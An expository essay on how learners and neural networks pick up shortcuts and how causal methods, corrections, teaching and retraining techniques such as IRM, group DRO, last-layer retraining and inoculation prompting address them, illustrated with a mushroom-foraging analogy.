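An intervention can separate causes from mere companions because it changes how a variable gets its value. In a structural equation model, each variable has an equation that sets its value from its direct causes and random noise. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) defines an intervention as replacing one or more of these equations and leaving the rest alone. When the forager paints caps brown, the paint determines their colour instead of the soil. The poison doesn't change, so cap colour is not a cause of it. If she adds the mineral to bare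 ground and more purple spores appear, the mineral is a cause of them. If changing the amount of poison changes the slug damage, the damage is an effect of the poison.

She should toss a coin to decide which patches get the mineral. If she chose the patches that looked promising, they might differ in some other way that affects the poison. The coin toss is unrelated to shade, moisture or anything else, so any large difference between treated and untreated patches must come from the treatment or from chance. The treatment must also change only what she means to change. A toxic paint, for example, would spoil the first experiment. Pfungst met both requirements fairly well with Clever Hans when he moved his head on purpose and kept the question the same.

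Many learners can't intervene. Researchers can't assign people to have a disease, and a program that only copies recorded human decisions may mistake a decision's effects for its reasons because it never takes actions and observes the results.

### A linear example

Conditions also vary without anyone planning it, and these differences can partly substitute for an experiment. Arjovsky and colleagues imagine a program that has learned to recognize cows from pictures in which most cows stand on grass. If 80% of the cows in one country's pictures stand on grass and 90% in another's, the difference is a clue that grass is not part of what makes something a cow. Researchers usually shuffle their data together before training, which destroys this clue.

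Arjovsky and colleagues show how the clue works with three equations:

- X₁ is random, with variance s.
- Y = X₁ + noise with variance s.
- X₂ = Y + noise with variance 1.

X₁ could be the amount of mineral in the soil, Y the amount of poison and X₂ how little the slugs have eaten. The task is to predict Y from X₁ and X₂. X₁ gives an estimate of Y with an error variance of s, and X₂ gives one with an error variance of 1. The best combination weights each estimate by the inverse of its variance, so the weights are in the ratio 1/s to 1. The weights are 1/(1 + s) for X₁ and s/(1 + s) for X₂ when scaled to add up to one.

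Now suppose that s is 10 in one forest and 20 in another. If the learner uses both variables, the weights on X₁ and X₂ are 0.09 and 0.91 in the first forest and 0.05 and 0.95 in the second. If it uses X₂ alone, the best weight is s/(s + ½), which also depends on the forest. The best weight stays the same only if the learner uses the cause, X₁, alone. It is then exactly 1 in both forests, because Y always equals X₁ plus noise.

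The stable rule, which uses only X₁, can be less accurate than a rule that also uses X₂. A learner that pools equal amounts of data from the two forests gives X₁ a weight of 1/16 and X₂ a weight of 15/16. The table compares the two rules' average squared errors.

| Conditions | Error using both features | Error using X₁ alone |
|---|---|---|
| First training forest (s = 10) | 0.92 | 10 |
| Second training forest (s = 20) | 0.96 | 20 |
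| New forest with s = 0.1 | 0.88 | 0.1 |
| New forest with s = 10, and noise in X₂ of variance 100 | 87.9 | 10 |

In the training forests, the rule that uses both features is far more accurate than the one that uses the cause alone. When s is 10, a small change in the slugs' habits would not reverse this, because the variance of the noise in X₂ has to rise from 1 to more than 11 before the cause alone predicts better.

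### Invariant prediction

Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, turned this idea into a method for finding causes. They call each set of conditions an environment. The distribution of an outcome given all its direct causes stays the same when something disturbs the other variables, provided that nothing interferes with the outcome itself. So for every possible set of features, they test whether one regression fits all the environments and leaves errors with the same distribution in each. They report only the features that appear in every set that passes.

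The method doesn't require anyone to know what differed between the environments, and it limits the chance of reporting a feature that isn't a cause. But it reports only features that belong to every passing set, and there may be none. If the environments are identical, for example, even the empty set passes. *Model-based causal feature selection for general response types* (2023) extends the approach to other kinds of outcome, including survival times. In hospital data grouped by how many other illnesses patients had, the full set of predictors failed the test, and the features common to every passing set were cancer and age.

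Testing every set becomes impractical with many features, since 20 features form about a million sets. It makes little sense for photographs, where no single pixel causes anything. It also fails on the linear example, because the errors left by X₁ have variance 10 in one forest and 20 in the other, so even the true cause fails the test.

Arjovsky and colleagues proposed invariant risk minimization (IRM) to deal with these problems. A network first converts the input into a representation Φ, which is a set of features that it constructs itself, and a simple classifier w then makes the prediction. If Rₑ is the average error in environment e, the objective is to

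minimize Σₑ Rₑ(w ∘ Φ), subject to w being the best possible classifier on top of Φ in every environment.

Errors can therefore differ between environments, as long as the best way to use the features is the same. This condition is hard to enforce exactly, so in practice the researchers fix w at 1 and penalize the squared slope of each environment's error as the prediction is scaled up or down. If the slope is zero in every environment, rescaling the prediction would not reduce the error in any of them.

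In the linear example, the pooled rule fails this check. Its predictions would be more accurate if multiplied by 0.985 in the first forest and by 1.008 in the second, while predictions from X₁ alone need no rescaling in either. But the difference between 0.985 and 1.008 is small, and with only 100 mushrooms from each forest, a difference that large would often arise by chance. In simulations with 1,000 examples from each of three environments, Arjovsky and colleagues found that IRM estimated the weights more accurately than ordinary training in every setting they tried, usually with errors orders of magnitude smaller.

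### How many environments?

Rosenfeld and colleagues analysed what IRM can guarantee. In their model, some features have a fixed relationship with the label, and others have a relationship that varies between environments. They assume unlimited data from each environment, so small samples can't cause any failure. When the features combine linearly, IRM finds the right rule if there are more environments than varying features. Otherwise it relies on varying features, and a rule that uses only those features can even have a lower training error than the right one.

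The forest example passes this test because it has two environments and one varying feature. A photograph's background could easily have thousands of varying features, but few datasets come from thousands of distinct places. Arjovsky and colleagues' theorem also requires many environments, although they found that two were often enough in experiments.

The result for nonlinear networks is worse. Rosenfeld and colleagues prove that such a network can almost satisfy the IRM objective, and behave almost exactly like the right rule on the training environments, yet rely on the varying features in any environment that differs enough from them. If the correlations reverse there, its accuracy is close to zero. This is a serious objection because methods like IRM are most needed for nonlinear networks.

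Tests on real data were disappointing too. In *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020) used seven collections of images to compare methods for coping with new conditions. When they carefully implemented ordinary training on the pooled data, it matched the best published results on all seven.

### Do causes transfer better?

Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, tested the underlying idea more directly. They took 16 prediction tasks from areas such as health, employment and voting, each with data from several groups or places, and used published research to sort the features by causal role. For diabetes, they were confident that education and past smoking, among other features, were causes. They put obesity in a wider "arguably causal" set because diabetes treatment can also cause weight gain, and they classed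 high blood pressure as an effect.

In all 16 tasks, models that used every available feature were more accurate than models limited to causes, in both familiar and new conditions. They also lost no more accuracy when conditions changed. Adding known effects to the causes improved accuracy in new conditions. IRM and similar methods generally did no better than standard models limited to the two causal sets (confident causes and arguable causes). *When Shifts Happen*, a presentation by another research group, reports that one standard method's accuracy on such data in new conditions was 69.9% with the confident causes, 76.7% with the arguable ones and 77.0% with all features.

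Nastl and Hardt stress that their findings don't contradict the theory, but they think its assumptions rarely hold in data of this kind. The theory requires a model to have all the direct causes, and for deaths in hospital they could confidently identify only 5 of 7,491 features as causes. Its guarantee of the smallest error also applies to the worst possible change, and most changes in practice are milder. In the linear example, the noise in X₂ could increase tenfold and the model with both features would still be better.

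Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, re-examined three of the tasks where the causal models had done worst. The relationship with the outcome changed most between places for many of the supposed causes, and hardly changed for many non-causal features. They conclude that either some features were misclassified or there were unmeasured confounders. In their own simulation, using all features worked better than using only the cause when the non-causal features kept their relationship with the outcome, but worse when that relationship reversed.

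Hidden confounders can also explain why non-causal features help. Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues (2025), in *When Shift Happens*, describe data in which the outcome rises with a feature inside every environment but falls with it in the pooled data, because a hidden factor differs between environments. This reversal is called Simpson's paradox. Ordinary regression and IRM both learned the wrong direction. Predictions improved after adding a feature that didn't cause the outcome but carried information about the hidden factor. Cap colour could help the forager in the same way if she couldn't test the soil.

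### Whether the benchmarks test the right thing

Another reply is that the benchmarks contain few of the changes that causal methods are meant to handle. In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) derive conditions a test must meet to show whether a model relies on spurious correlations. On a test that meets them, models that do better in familiar conditions should not reliably do better in new ones. On most popular benchmarks they reliably do, so a model that uses every correlation scores well.

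Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) describes a model that was supposed to detect collapsed lungs but had learned to look for chest tubes, which doctors insert after the diagnosis. The model could therefore miss the untreated patients who most needed help. A benchmark in which nearly every patient already had a tube would not reveal this. Salaudeen and colleagues recommend looking for data from natural interventions, such as a pandemic, that break the usual correlations.

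This reply is right about what the benchmarks can show, but it doesn't make causal methods useful in the cases that Nastl and Hardt studied. Those cases involved real differences between groups of people, and a hospital or government office that expected similar differences would do better to use all the features. Nastl and Hardt ask supporters of causal methods to produce real datasets on which they win. *Causally-informed Deep Learning towards Explainable and Generalizable Outcomes Prediction in Critical Care* (2025) offers some evidence. Its model used only direct causes and was trained on younger patients, yet it still predicted accurately for patients aged 76 or over. But the paper acknowledges that other variables may contain information that the causes don't capture.

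The choice is easier if the learner can check a few cases from the new setting. *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* (Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a skin cancer model applied to patients with a different skin tone. One symptom will look different in these patients, and a second may or may not. If the second is unchanged, a model that uses it along with the causes will be better than one that uses the causes alone. Causal knowledge narrows the choice to these two models, both trained on plentiful old data, and the learner can then choose between them using data from a small number of new patients.

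For linear models, Kostin and colleagues prove that the number of new cases this takes is proportional to the logarithm of the number of candidate models, divided by the gap in error between the best model and its rivals. Halving the gap doubles the number of cases needed. With too few cases, no method can reliably pick the best model. Large changes in conditions tend to produce large gaps, so causal knowledge helps most when conditions change a lot. The forager could bring two rules to a new valley, one based on the soil alone and one that also uses slug damage. If the slugs there behave very differently, a few spore prints should be enough for her to tell which rule to use.

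## What should a learner conclude from a correction?

The forager can use a few spore prints to find out which of two rules works in a new valley, but she may not know which mushrooms to check. A companion who knows mushrooms better can help by telling her when she gets one wrong. A correction is information from outside the learner's own data that an answer, or the reason for it, was wrong.

### One correction against a hundred agreeing cases

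Suppose the forager is sure that either the cap rule or the spore rule holds without exception, and thinks the cap rule is nine times as likely. She then learns the labels of a hundred ordinary mushrooms, each with either a red cap and purple spores or a brown cap and yellow spores. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds between two hypotheses by the ratio of the evidence's probabilities under each. These labels are equally probable under both rules, so the ratio is 1 and the odds stay at 9 to 1, however many such mushrooms she sees.

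Next she picks a mushroom with a brown cap and purple spores and calls it safe, and her companion tells her it is poisonous. If the companion is mistaken 1% of the time, this correction had a probability of 99% under the spore rule and 1% under the cap rule. The odds become 1 × 99 to 9 × 1, or 11 to 1 for the spore rule. Mushrooms on which the two rules agree could not have changed the odds, however many she saw. But if the companion is mistaken 20% of the time, the odds are 9 × 20 to 1 × 80, or 9 to 4, still in favor of the cap rule.

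If the chance of a mistake is e, each independent correction multiplies the odds for the spore rule by (1 − e)/e. The spore rule would move ahead after two such corrections from a companion who is mistaken 20% of the time, or six from one who is mistaken 40% of the time. A companion who always confuses the same two species adds no evidence by repeating the mistake, because those corrections aren't independent. A biased corrector can even teach a new shortcut.

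The forager may also be unsure how far to trust her companion. Suppose she thinks he is equally likely to be an expert who is wrong 1% of the time or a bluffer who guesses at random. After the correction, she still favors the cap rule by about 3 to 1. Because she was so confident in that shortcut, her probability that he is an expert falls from 50% to 18%, even though his correction was good.

Cases where both rules agree can help with this problem. If the companion had first labeled ten ordinary mushrooms as both rules predict, she would be almost certain that he was an expert, because a bluffer would do that only once in 1,024 attempts. The same correction would then put the spore rule ahead by more than 10 to 1.

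### Three ways to read a correction

The correction might mean that the cap rule is wrong. It might also mean that this mushroom is a special case ("go by the cap, except under this oak"), or that the companion made a mistake. Two further checks would separate these explanations:

| Check | If the cap rule is wrong | If this oak is a special case | If the companion was mistaken |
|---|---|---|---|
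| Another expert examines the same mushroom | Poisonous | Poisonous | Safe |
| An expert examines a mushroom with a brown cap and purple spores from elsewhere | Poisonous | Safe | Safe |

After the correction, the forager can always invent a special case that fits perfectly, but she could have invented one for any other place just as easily. Suppose there are 100 such places, and she originally thought that a cap rule with one exceptional place was as likely as the spore rule. If each place was equally likely to be the exception, this oak's share of that probability was only a hundredth, so after the correction the spore rule is 100 times as probable as a cap rule with an exception here. She should take the special case more seriously if she already had reason to think the oak was unusual.

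### From "wrong" to a reason

How much ambiguity remains after a correction depends on what it tells the learner. Suppose a learner sorts mushrooms into safe, bitter, sickening and deadly, and calls a deadly one safe. If her companion only says "wrong", three categories remain possible. If he says "deadly", she knows the right category but not which feature misled her.

He could instead show her two mushrooms that are alike except for their spores, one deadly and one safe. The pair shows that the spores make a difference, at least in mushrooms like these. Or he could give a reason: "Purple spores are what's poisonous, and the cap usually matches them." That covers mushrooms of every shape and size, and it explains why her rule worked so well. But she has to understand the reason and trust him about more than one mushroom.

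The philosopher John Pollock's distinction between two kinds of defeaters, which are reasons to give up a belief, helps explain what a stated reason adds to a correction. A rebutting defeater is evidence that the belief is false. An undercutting defeater is evidence that the grounds for the belief don't support it, which leaves open whether it is true. In Pollock's standard example of undercutting, someone believes an object is red because it looks red, then learns that a red light is shining on it. The object may still be red, but its appearance is no longer a good reason to think so.

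Pfungst found both kinds of evidence about Clever Hans. The jerk of the questioner's head undercut the case that the horse could add, since it explained his right answers without any arithmetic. The horse's failure on the whispered sums was evidence that he could not add.

Suppose the forager has twenty brown-capped mushrooms in her basket. If her companion tells her that one is poisonous, she may throw it out and keep the other nineteen, especially if she decides it was a special case. Suppose he instead tells her that cap colour has nothing to do with poison in this valley. If half the mushrooms there are poisonous, the risk she should assign to each of the twenty rises from 1% to 50%. She also has no replacement rule until he tells her about the spores.

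### How few examples a teacher needs

A teacher who can only show examples can still convey a lot by choosing them well. Zilles, Lange and colleagues (2011), in *Models of Cooperative Teaching and Learning*, note that most models of machine learning assume that examples arrive at random or come from an adversary. Goldman and Kearns (1992), in *On the Complexity of Teaching*, study a helpful teacher instead. They define the teaching dimension of a set of rules as the number of examples a teacher needs to teach the hardest rule in the set. The examples must rule out every other rule in the set, so that any learner who considers only rules that fit the examples will find the right one. This requirement prevents cheating, such as the teacher and learner agreeing beforehand that the third mushroom stands for the third rule.

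Suppose the forager considers ten yes/no features, including purple spores and a red cap. She knows that a mushroom is poisonous if it has every feature in some set, but not which set, so there are 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possible rules. If purple spores are all that matters, a teacher needs just two examples:

- A poisonous mushroom with purple spores and none of the other nine features, which shows that none of those nine is necessary.
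- A safe mushroom that is identical except for its yellow spores, which shows that purple spores are necessary.

If r features are necessary, the teacher shows one poisonous mushroom that has only those features, then r safe ones, each lacking a different one of them. Goldman and Kearns prove that no shorter sequence works unless every feature matters, in which case the poisonous example is unnecessary. If the learner also doesn't know whether a feature's presence or its absence counts, the teacher needs a second poisonous mushroom with all the irrelevant features reversed.

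Learning from random examples would take far longer. To reject the rule "red cap and purple spores", the forager has to find a poisonous mushroom with a brown cap. If half the exceptions are poisonous, only one in 200 mushrooms in her forest is of this kind.

*A Computational Teaching Theory for Bayesian Learners* (Zhu, 2012) makes a similar comparison for a rule with a threshold, such as "mushrooms taller than h are poisonous". The learner's error is roughly 1/n after n random examples, and roughly 1/2ⁿ if the learner chooses which n cases to ask about. Reducing the error to 1% takes around 100 random examples or 7 well-chosen questions. A teacher needs only two examples, one just above the threshold and one just below it.

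These figures depend on how the learner learns. *The Teaching Dimension of Linear Learners* (2015) points out that the classic theory assumes a learner who keeps track of every rule that fits the data. A neural network doesn't do this, so a pair of mushrooms that would show an ideal learner which rule is right might hardly change what a trained network relies on.

### Three Dalmatians

The forager learned nothing about which rule was right from her hundred ordinary mushrooms, because she would have come across the same mushrooms under either rule. Examples on which the rules agree can be informative if they come from the category she is trying to learn. *Word Learning as Bayesian Inference* (Xu and Tenenbaum, 2007) explains how this could help people learn words.

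Suppose someone points to a Dalmatian and calls it a "fep", which might mean "dog" or "Dalmatian". If each example is drawn at random from the things the word applies to, n examples that fit a meaning covering K things have a probability of 1/Kⁿ under that meaning. Xu and Tenenbaum call this the size principle. If there are five times as many dogs as Dalmatians, each Dalmatian called a "fep" multiplies the odds of "Dalmatian" over "dog" by five. A learner who initially thinks "dog" is 20 times as likely should still favor it by 4 to 1 after one Dalmatian, but should favor "Dalmatian" by about 6 to 1 after three. Three Dalmatians are consistent with "dog", but they would be a suspicious coincidence if the examples were random dogs.

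In an experiment, 22 adults helped a puppet, which spoke another language, pick out objects from a set of 24. After seeing one example, such as a Dalmatian, they chose 76% of the objects that shared only its broader category, such as other breeds of dog. After three nearly identical examples, they chose only 16% of these objects. After three examples that varied within the broader category, such as different kinds of dog, they chose 91%.

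A later experiment with 36 children aged three and four tested whether hearing the word more often had the same effect. An adult labeled either one object three times or three similar objects once each. The children accepted 40% of the broader matches after the single object and 6% after the three objects. They were right to treat the two cases differently, so the forager should also give less weight to three repetitions of one correction than to corrections about three different mushrooms.

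A negative example can narrow a word's meaning faster. In Xu and Tenenbaum's model, a learner who has seen one Dalmatian called a fep can rule out "dog" after hearing that a Labrador is not a fep. A learner who is told that feps are a kind of dog can also rule out "animal".

The size principle applies only if the examples are a fair sample of the category. In a related study, Xu and Tenenbaum had the teacher label three similar objects for some learners. Other learners saw one labeled object and chose two more themselves, and the teacher confirmed both choices. These learners had a reason to choose objects like the first, since those were more likely to be right, so the similarity was to be expected. As the theory predicts, they applied the word more broadly than learners whose teacher had chosen all three.

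The original study found an effect size of 1.49 for adults but tested only 14 of them. Lewis and Frank recruited 1,185 people for five replications in *Understanding the Effect of Social Context on Learning*. All five results were in the predicted direction, but only two were statistically significant. Combined with the original results, they gave an effect size of 0.53, about a third of the first estimate. People seem to take account of who chose the examples, but less than the original study suggested. Infants may do so too, as Gweon, Tenenbaum and Schulz (2010) argue in *Infants consider both the sample and the sampling process in inductive generalization*.

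Researchers also disagree about why three similar examples narrow a word's meaning. Spencer, Perone and colleagues found that the effect did not hold when people saw the objects one at a time, and that six objects narrowed the meaning no more than three. Lewis and Frank (2018) found the effect whether people saw the objects together or one at a time. Caplan (2025), in *Word learning as category formation*, reanalysed their data and found support for both sides. More examples made people apply a word more narrowly, and seeing the examples one at a time made them apply it more broadly.

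Caplan reproduces both effects with a model that stores the features a learner happens to notice and never compares the probabilities of different meanings. The size principle may therefore describe roughly what people conclude, but not how they reach those conclusions. Jenkins et al. (2015) also found that children who knew more about categories applied words more broadly after several similar examples, the opposite of the Bayesian model's prediction about development.

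### When silence is evidence

Teaching someone that a rule has no exceptions can take many examples. Suppose there are 100 kinds of mushroom, and the cap rule either always works or fails for exactly one kind. If there is an exception, a teacher can reveal it with one example. If there is none, each example rules out only one possible exception, so the teacher has to show all 100 kinds. Counting the case with no exception, there are 101 possible rules, and Goldman and Kearns prove that teaching one rule from a set of 101 never requires more than 100 examples.

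The problem disappears if the learner expects the teacher to reveal any exception. *The Complexity of Learning Acyclic Conditional Preference Networks* (2018) works through an equivalent case using recursive teaching. The teacher and learner first set aside the rules that one example can teach, which here are the 100 rules with an exception. That leaves only the rule with no exceptions, which the teacher can convey by giving no examples.

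Silence is informative only if the corrector is paying attention, knows the answer and is willing to speak up. Suppose the forager puts a brown-capped mushroom that has a 1% chance of being poisonous in her basket. If her companion objects to 90% of poisonous mushrooms and never to safe ones, his silence lowers that chance to about 0.1%. If he is looking the other way, the chance stays at 1%.

His silence also doesn't mean he approves of her reasons. If he checks only her answers, he will find nothing to correct for 99 out of 100 mushrooms, whether she judges them by their caps or their spores. To find out whether she is using the right feature, she could tell him how she decided.

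### The squeaking toy

Children seem to draw conclusions from what a teacher leaves out. Bonawitz, Shafto and colleagues (2011), in *The double-edged sword of pedagogy*, gave 85 preschoolers a new toy with four hidden functions. It could squeak, light up and play notes, and it had a mirror inside one tube. An adult told one group that she would show them how the toy worked, then made it squeak. With a second group she did the same but broke off, saying she had to go and write something down. With a third group she seemed to discover the squeak by accident, and with a fourth she only looked at the toy. All the children then played with it alone.

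| What the adult did | Kinds of action the children tried | Share of playtime spent on the squeaker | Other functions found, out of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taught the squeak | 4.00 | 68% | 0.72 |
| Taught the squeak, then broke off | 5.30 | 53% | 1.30 |
| Found the squeak "by accident" | 5.90 | 38% | 1.20 |
| Only looked at the toy | 6.15 | Not compared | 1.15 |

Bonawitz and colleagues explain the results with a Bayesian model in which the learner assumes that a helpful teacher chooses the evidence that best conveys the truth. A teacher who knew about the light and the music would have shown them, so the fact that she didn't suggests the toy doesn't have them. This inference fails if the teacher had to stop early or didn't know the toy, and the children in those groups explored more.

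In a second experiment, with 64 preschoolers, some children overheard the lesson instead of receiving it. They found an average of 0.75 other functions if the adult was teaching another child and 1.31 if she was teaching a parent. Children taught directly found 0.50, and those who saw the adult make the toy squeak for her own amusement found 1.00. The researchers suggest that children expect a lesson for another child to suit them too, because other children know about as much as they do. The researchers could not entirely rule out that the children paid less attention when the adult was talking to a parent.

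The children's inference was reasonable, but it was wrong because the adult had deliberately left out three functions. A correction could mislead the forager in the same way, although the experiments did not test this. If her companion says only that the cap rule fails under the oak, she may conclude that it works everywhere else. He could prevent this by adding that he hasn't checked the rest of the forest.

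## Which corrections change what a trained model relies on?

A forager who learns that spores matter and caps don't can change her rule at once. A neural network usually needs more training, and it may correct its answers on a few exceptions by memorizing them, without relying less on the shortcut. In CoinRun, adding exceptions to just 2% of the levels helped, but developers often have very few exceptions or don't know which examples are exceptions.

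### The Waterbirds test

Researchers often compare corrections on Waterbirds, a set of composite photographs that each show a bird in front of land or water. The task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds. In 95% of the training images the background matches the bird, so a network can classify most of them correctly from the background alone. Worst-group accuracy is the lowest accuracy among the four combinations of bird type and background.

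The table gives scores that Mulchandani and Kim (2025) collected in *Severing Spurious Correlations with Data Pruning* to compare with their own data-pruning method. The average weights each combination by its share of the training images. The older scores are now mainly of historical interest.

| Correction | Does it need labels for the training exceptions? | Worst-group accuracy | Average accuracy |
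|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | 74.8% | 98.1% |
| Group DRO (2020) | Yes | 86.0% | 93.2% |
| Training twice (2021) | No | 86.7% | 93.3% |
| Last-layer retraining (2022) | Yes | 90.2% | 97.0% |
| Data pruning (2025) | Yes | 90.9% | 92.5% |

All four corrections raised worst-group accuracy and lowered average accuracy, though last-layer retraining lowered it by only about one point. The last two worst-group scores differ by about as much as scores vary between training runs.

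### Reweighting and retraining

Group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO), which Shiori Sagawa and colleagues tested on Waterbirds, changes how much each group counts in training. In ordinary training, a group with 1% of the images has only 1% of the weight in the average error that training reduces. Group DRO multiplies each group's error by a factor and raises that factor for groups whose error has been high, so the network learns most from the group it handles worst. The method requires every training image to be labeled with its group beforehand.

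Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, explain that this can fail because once a network has memorized a handful of exceptions, its error on them is close to zero, and multiplying that error has little effect. Sagawa and colleagues therefore strongly penalized large weights and stopped training early. They also added C/√n to the error of each group, where n is the number of examples in the group and C is a constant. The added term is seven times as large for a group of 8 images as for a group of 392.

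Polina Kirichenko and colleagues found that retraining the last layer is often enough. The earlier layers of a network turn an image into a list of features, and the last layer weights these to produce the answer. The researchers kept the earlier layers fixed and retrained the last one on a small set with equal numbers from every group. In such a set the background doesn't predict the type of bird, so the weight on the background falls and the weight on the bird rises. The method's success showed that many networks had already learned the core feature but had given it too little weight, as the single unit trained on mushroom photographs did with the spores. Retraining the last layer can't help if the earlier layers never learned the core feature.

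### Edited examples

People can also make new examples by changing an existing one just enough to flip its label. If "The acting was good" becomes "The acting was not good" in a movie review, only the "not" changes, so the pair shows that the director's name or the length of the review didn't decide the label.

Joshi and He argued in 2022 that such pairs can also teach a model to ignore features that matter. When adding "not" turns a positive review negative, "good" appears in both versions, so it looks as irrelevant as the director's name. A model trained only on such pairs might call "The acting was bad" positive because it contains no "not". More edits of the same kind would not correct this, but swapping "good" for "bad" in some reviews would. People tend to make the same few kinds of edit, so the benefit of collecting more edits levels off.

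### A few hard examples

Mulchandani and Kim found that a network can learn a shortcut mostly from a small share of the examples that contain it. They drew a line through the middle of 100 images from one class in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs. These images made up 2% of the class and 0.2% of the training set. After training a network, they drew the same line on images from another class and counted how many the network assigned to the first class. It assigned almost none there when the 100 training images were the easiest in their class to recognize, and almost all when they were the hardest. They measured difficulty before adding any lines, using the size of a network's error on each image early in training.

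This fits the way training uses features together to reduce the same error. In an easy image, the object itself soon removes the error, so there is none left for the line to reduce. The networks did use the line on easy images at first, but stopped later in training. In a hard image, some error remains that the line can reduce.

Removing the hard examples can therefore remove the shortcut. In another test, networks learned to classify celebrity photographs as male or female from a training set where 10% of the men and none of the women wore glasses. The networks often misclassified women with glasses. Accuracy on these women improved greatly when Mulchandani and Kim removed the hardest tenth of the men with glasses from the training set. Removing as many as 97% of the men with glasses, starting with the easiest, didn't help.

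Glasses were about as common among hard images as among easy ones, so removing the hardest images of each class also worked, without any information about who wore glasses. The same approach would backfire on Waterbirds, where the background is such a strong cue that most images with a matching background are easy, and the hardest images are mostly those whose background doesn't match the bird. Mulchandani and Kim therefore used group labels there and removed only hard images in which the background matched the bird.

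### When exceptions are scarce

Delzer and Bender note that earlier tests of group DRO and last-layer retraining often had hundreds of exceptions to the shortcut to learn from. Medical researchers may have only a few, so Delzer and Bender built data sets with 800 training images in which at least one class matched the shortcut 98% of the time. Each kind of exception had 8 images for training and 2 for choosing between versions of a model. In one task, a network had to recognize a smile, and the shortcut was how opaque a watermark looked. In another, it had to detect cancer in tissue, and the shortcut was a tint that differed between hospitals. They also used a somewhat larger set of real images of ovarian follicles, in which follicle size was a misleading sign of maturity.

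They compared group DRO and last-layer retraining with three newer methods:

- P-ClArC finds the direction in the network's internal activity that corresponds to the shortcut and removes it.
- RR-ClArC finds the same direction and trains the network with a penalty for responding to it.
- Counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD) alters each image until the network's answer changes, then asks a teacher whether the right answer has changed too. If it hasn't, the altered image joins the training set with its original label.

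CFKD also uses edited examples, but it keeps those in which the edit changed the shortcut but not the label. The table shows results averaged over all nine data sets. Methods that need group labels were given correct ones. The first column of numbers weights all groups equally.

| Correction | Average accuracy across groups | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64.7% | 22.3% |
| Last-layer retraining | 68.8% | 35.8% |
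| Group DRO | 71.3% | 48.4% |
| P-ClArC | 75.2% | 47.9% |
| RR-ClArC | 78.9% | 60.5% |
| CFKD | 84.1% | 63.4% |

CFKD had the highest average accuracy across groups on six of the nine data sets. But on one version of the cancer data, it left this average unchanged and lowered worst-group accuracy from 42.1% to 36.2%.

The comparison probably makes the older methods look worse than they are. Last-layer retraining works best on images that the network has not seen, but Delzer and Bender reused training images so that every method had the same data. The networks already classified most of these images correctly, which left little error to learn from. On the follicle images, where the smallest group had 93 training examples and the network still made mistakes, retraining raised the average across groups from 72.5% to 82.7%. Group DRO normally guides training from the start, but Delzer and Bender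 applied it to networks that had already learned the shortcut. CFKD, which Bender helped develop, also had an advantage because its teacher was a second network trained on balanced data, standing in for a human expert.

With so few exceptions, it was also hard to tell which version of a model was best. A model that gets half of all exceptions right has a one in four chance of getting both held-back exceptions right, so about five of 20 such models would look perfect. On the follicle images, the version of P-ClArC that did best on the held-back images scored 76.6% on new ones, while a version that differed in one setting would have scored 81.1%. Developers with only a handful of exceptions may therefore benefit more from finding more of them than from trying another method.

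### Three ways to train a language model

After a language model has learned to predict text, companies usually train it further on examples that can also contain shortcuts. Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues (2025) compared three methods for this further training in *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models*. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to reproduce good answers. Direct preference optimization (DPO) and Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO) also use bad answers, and train the model to make good answers more likely relative to bad ones.

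The researchers put a spurious pattern into 10% or 90% of the training data and tested the models on a wider range of questions. The table shows how accuracy changed between the two levels, averaged over three sizes of the Llama model.

| Task and pattern in the good answers | SFT | DPO | KTO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic, result always from 1 to 5 | 53.8% → 64.3% | 78.7% → 77.9% | 80.0% → 75.1% |
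| Questions about a text, answer includes a date | 39.9% → 42.3% | 31.1% → 30.2% | 30.4% → 31.7% |
| Questions about a text, answer is always "no answer" | 46.5% → 10.8% | 30.9% → 28.4% | 30.7% → 20.0% |

Shuieh and colleagues conclude that no method is best for every task, since DPO and KTO had better overall scores at arithmetic and SFT usually had better ones on questions about a text. The change in score when the share of examples with the pattern rises from 10% to 90% is a better measure of how far the pattern misled a model. By that measure DPO was the most stable, perhaps partly because it changed the models less. SFT used a learning rate almost seven times as high and went through the data three times instead of once. More of the pattern did not always do harm, since SFT became more accurate at arithmetic when 90% of the examples had answers from 1 to 5.

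### Inoculation prompting

Naming the intended feature in a prompt can make a language model rely on it more. In inoculation prompting, developers instead ask for the unwanted behaviour during training, then leave the request out when they use the model.

Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, trained GPT-4.1 on answers to maths problems that were all in Spanish and all in capital letters. After ordinary training, the model also answered unrelated questions in Spanish and in capitals. When every training example began with the instruction "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered in English without the instruction, but still often used capitals. When the instruction was to capitalize instead, the model later answered in Spanish with hardly any capitals. The Spanish instruction also made GPT-4.1 learn capitals less well, though this did not happen with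 a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B.

Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in a separate paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*, tested the method on a shortcut by training a model to score restaurant reviews from 0 to 4. In the training data, all reviews that mentioned ambiance scored 3 or 4, and all others scored 2 or less. The correlation was reversed in the test data. A training prompt that told the model to give higher scores to reviews mentioning ambiance made it much more accurate on the test, and the best such prompt recovered most of the accuracy lost to the shortcut. Prompts that named something else, such as food or shoe size, were much less effective.

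Both groups think the method works because the prompt reduces how much training has to change the model. Suppose a model gives a Spanish answer a probability of 1 in 1,000 when the prompt doesn't ask for Spanish, and 90% when it does. The loss on a Spanish training answer is about 10 bits in the first case and 0.15 bits in the second. With the prompt, the model can fit the answer without learning to use Spanish by default. As in blocking, an outcome that is already expected produces little learning.

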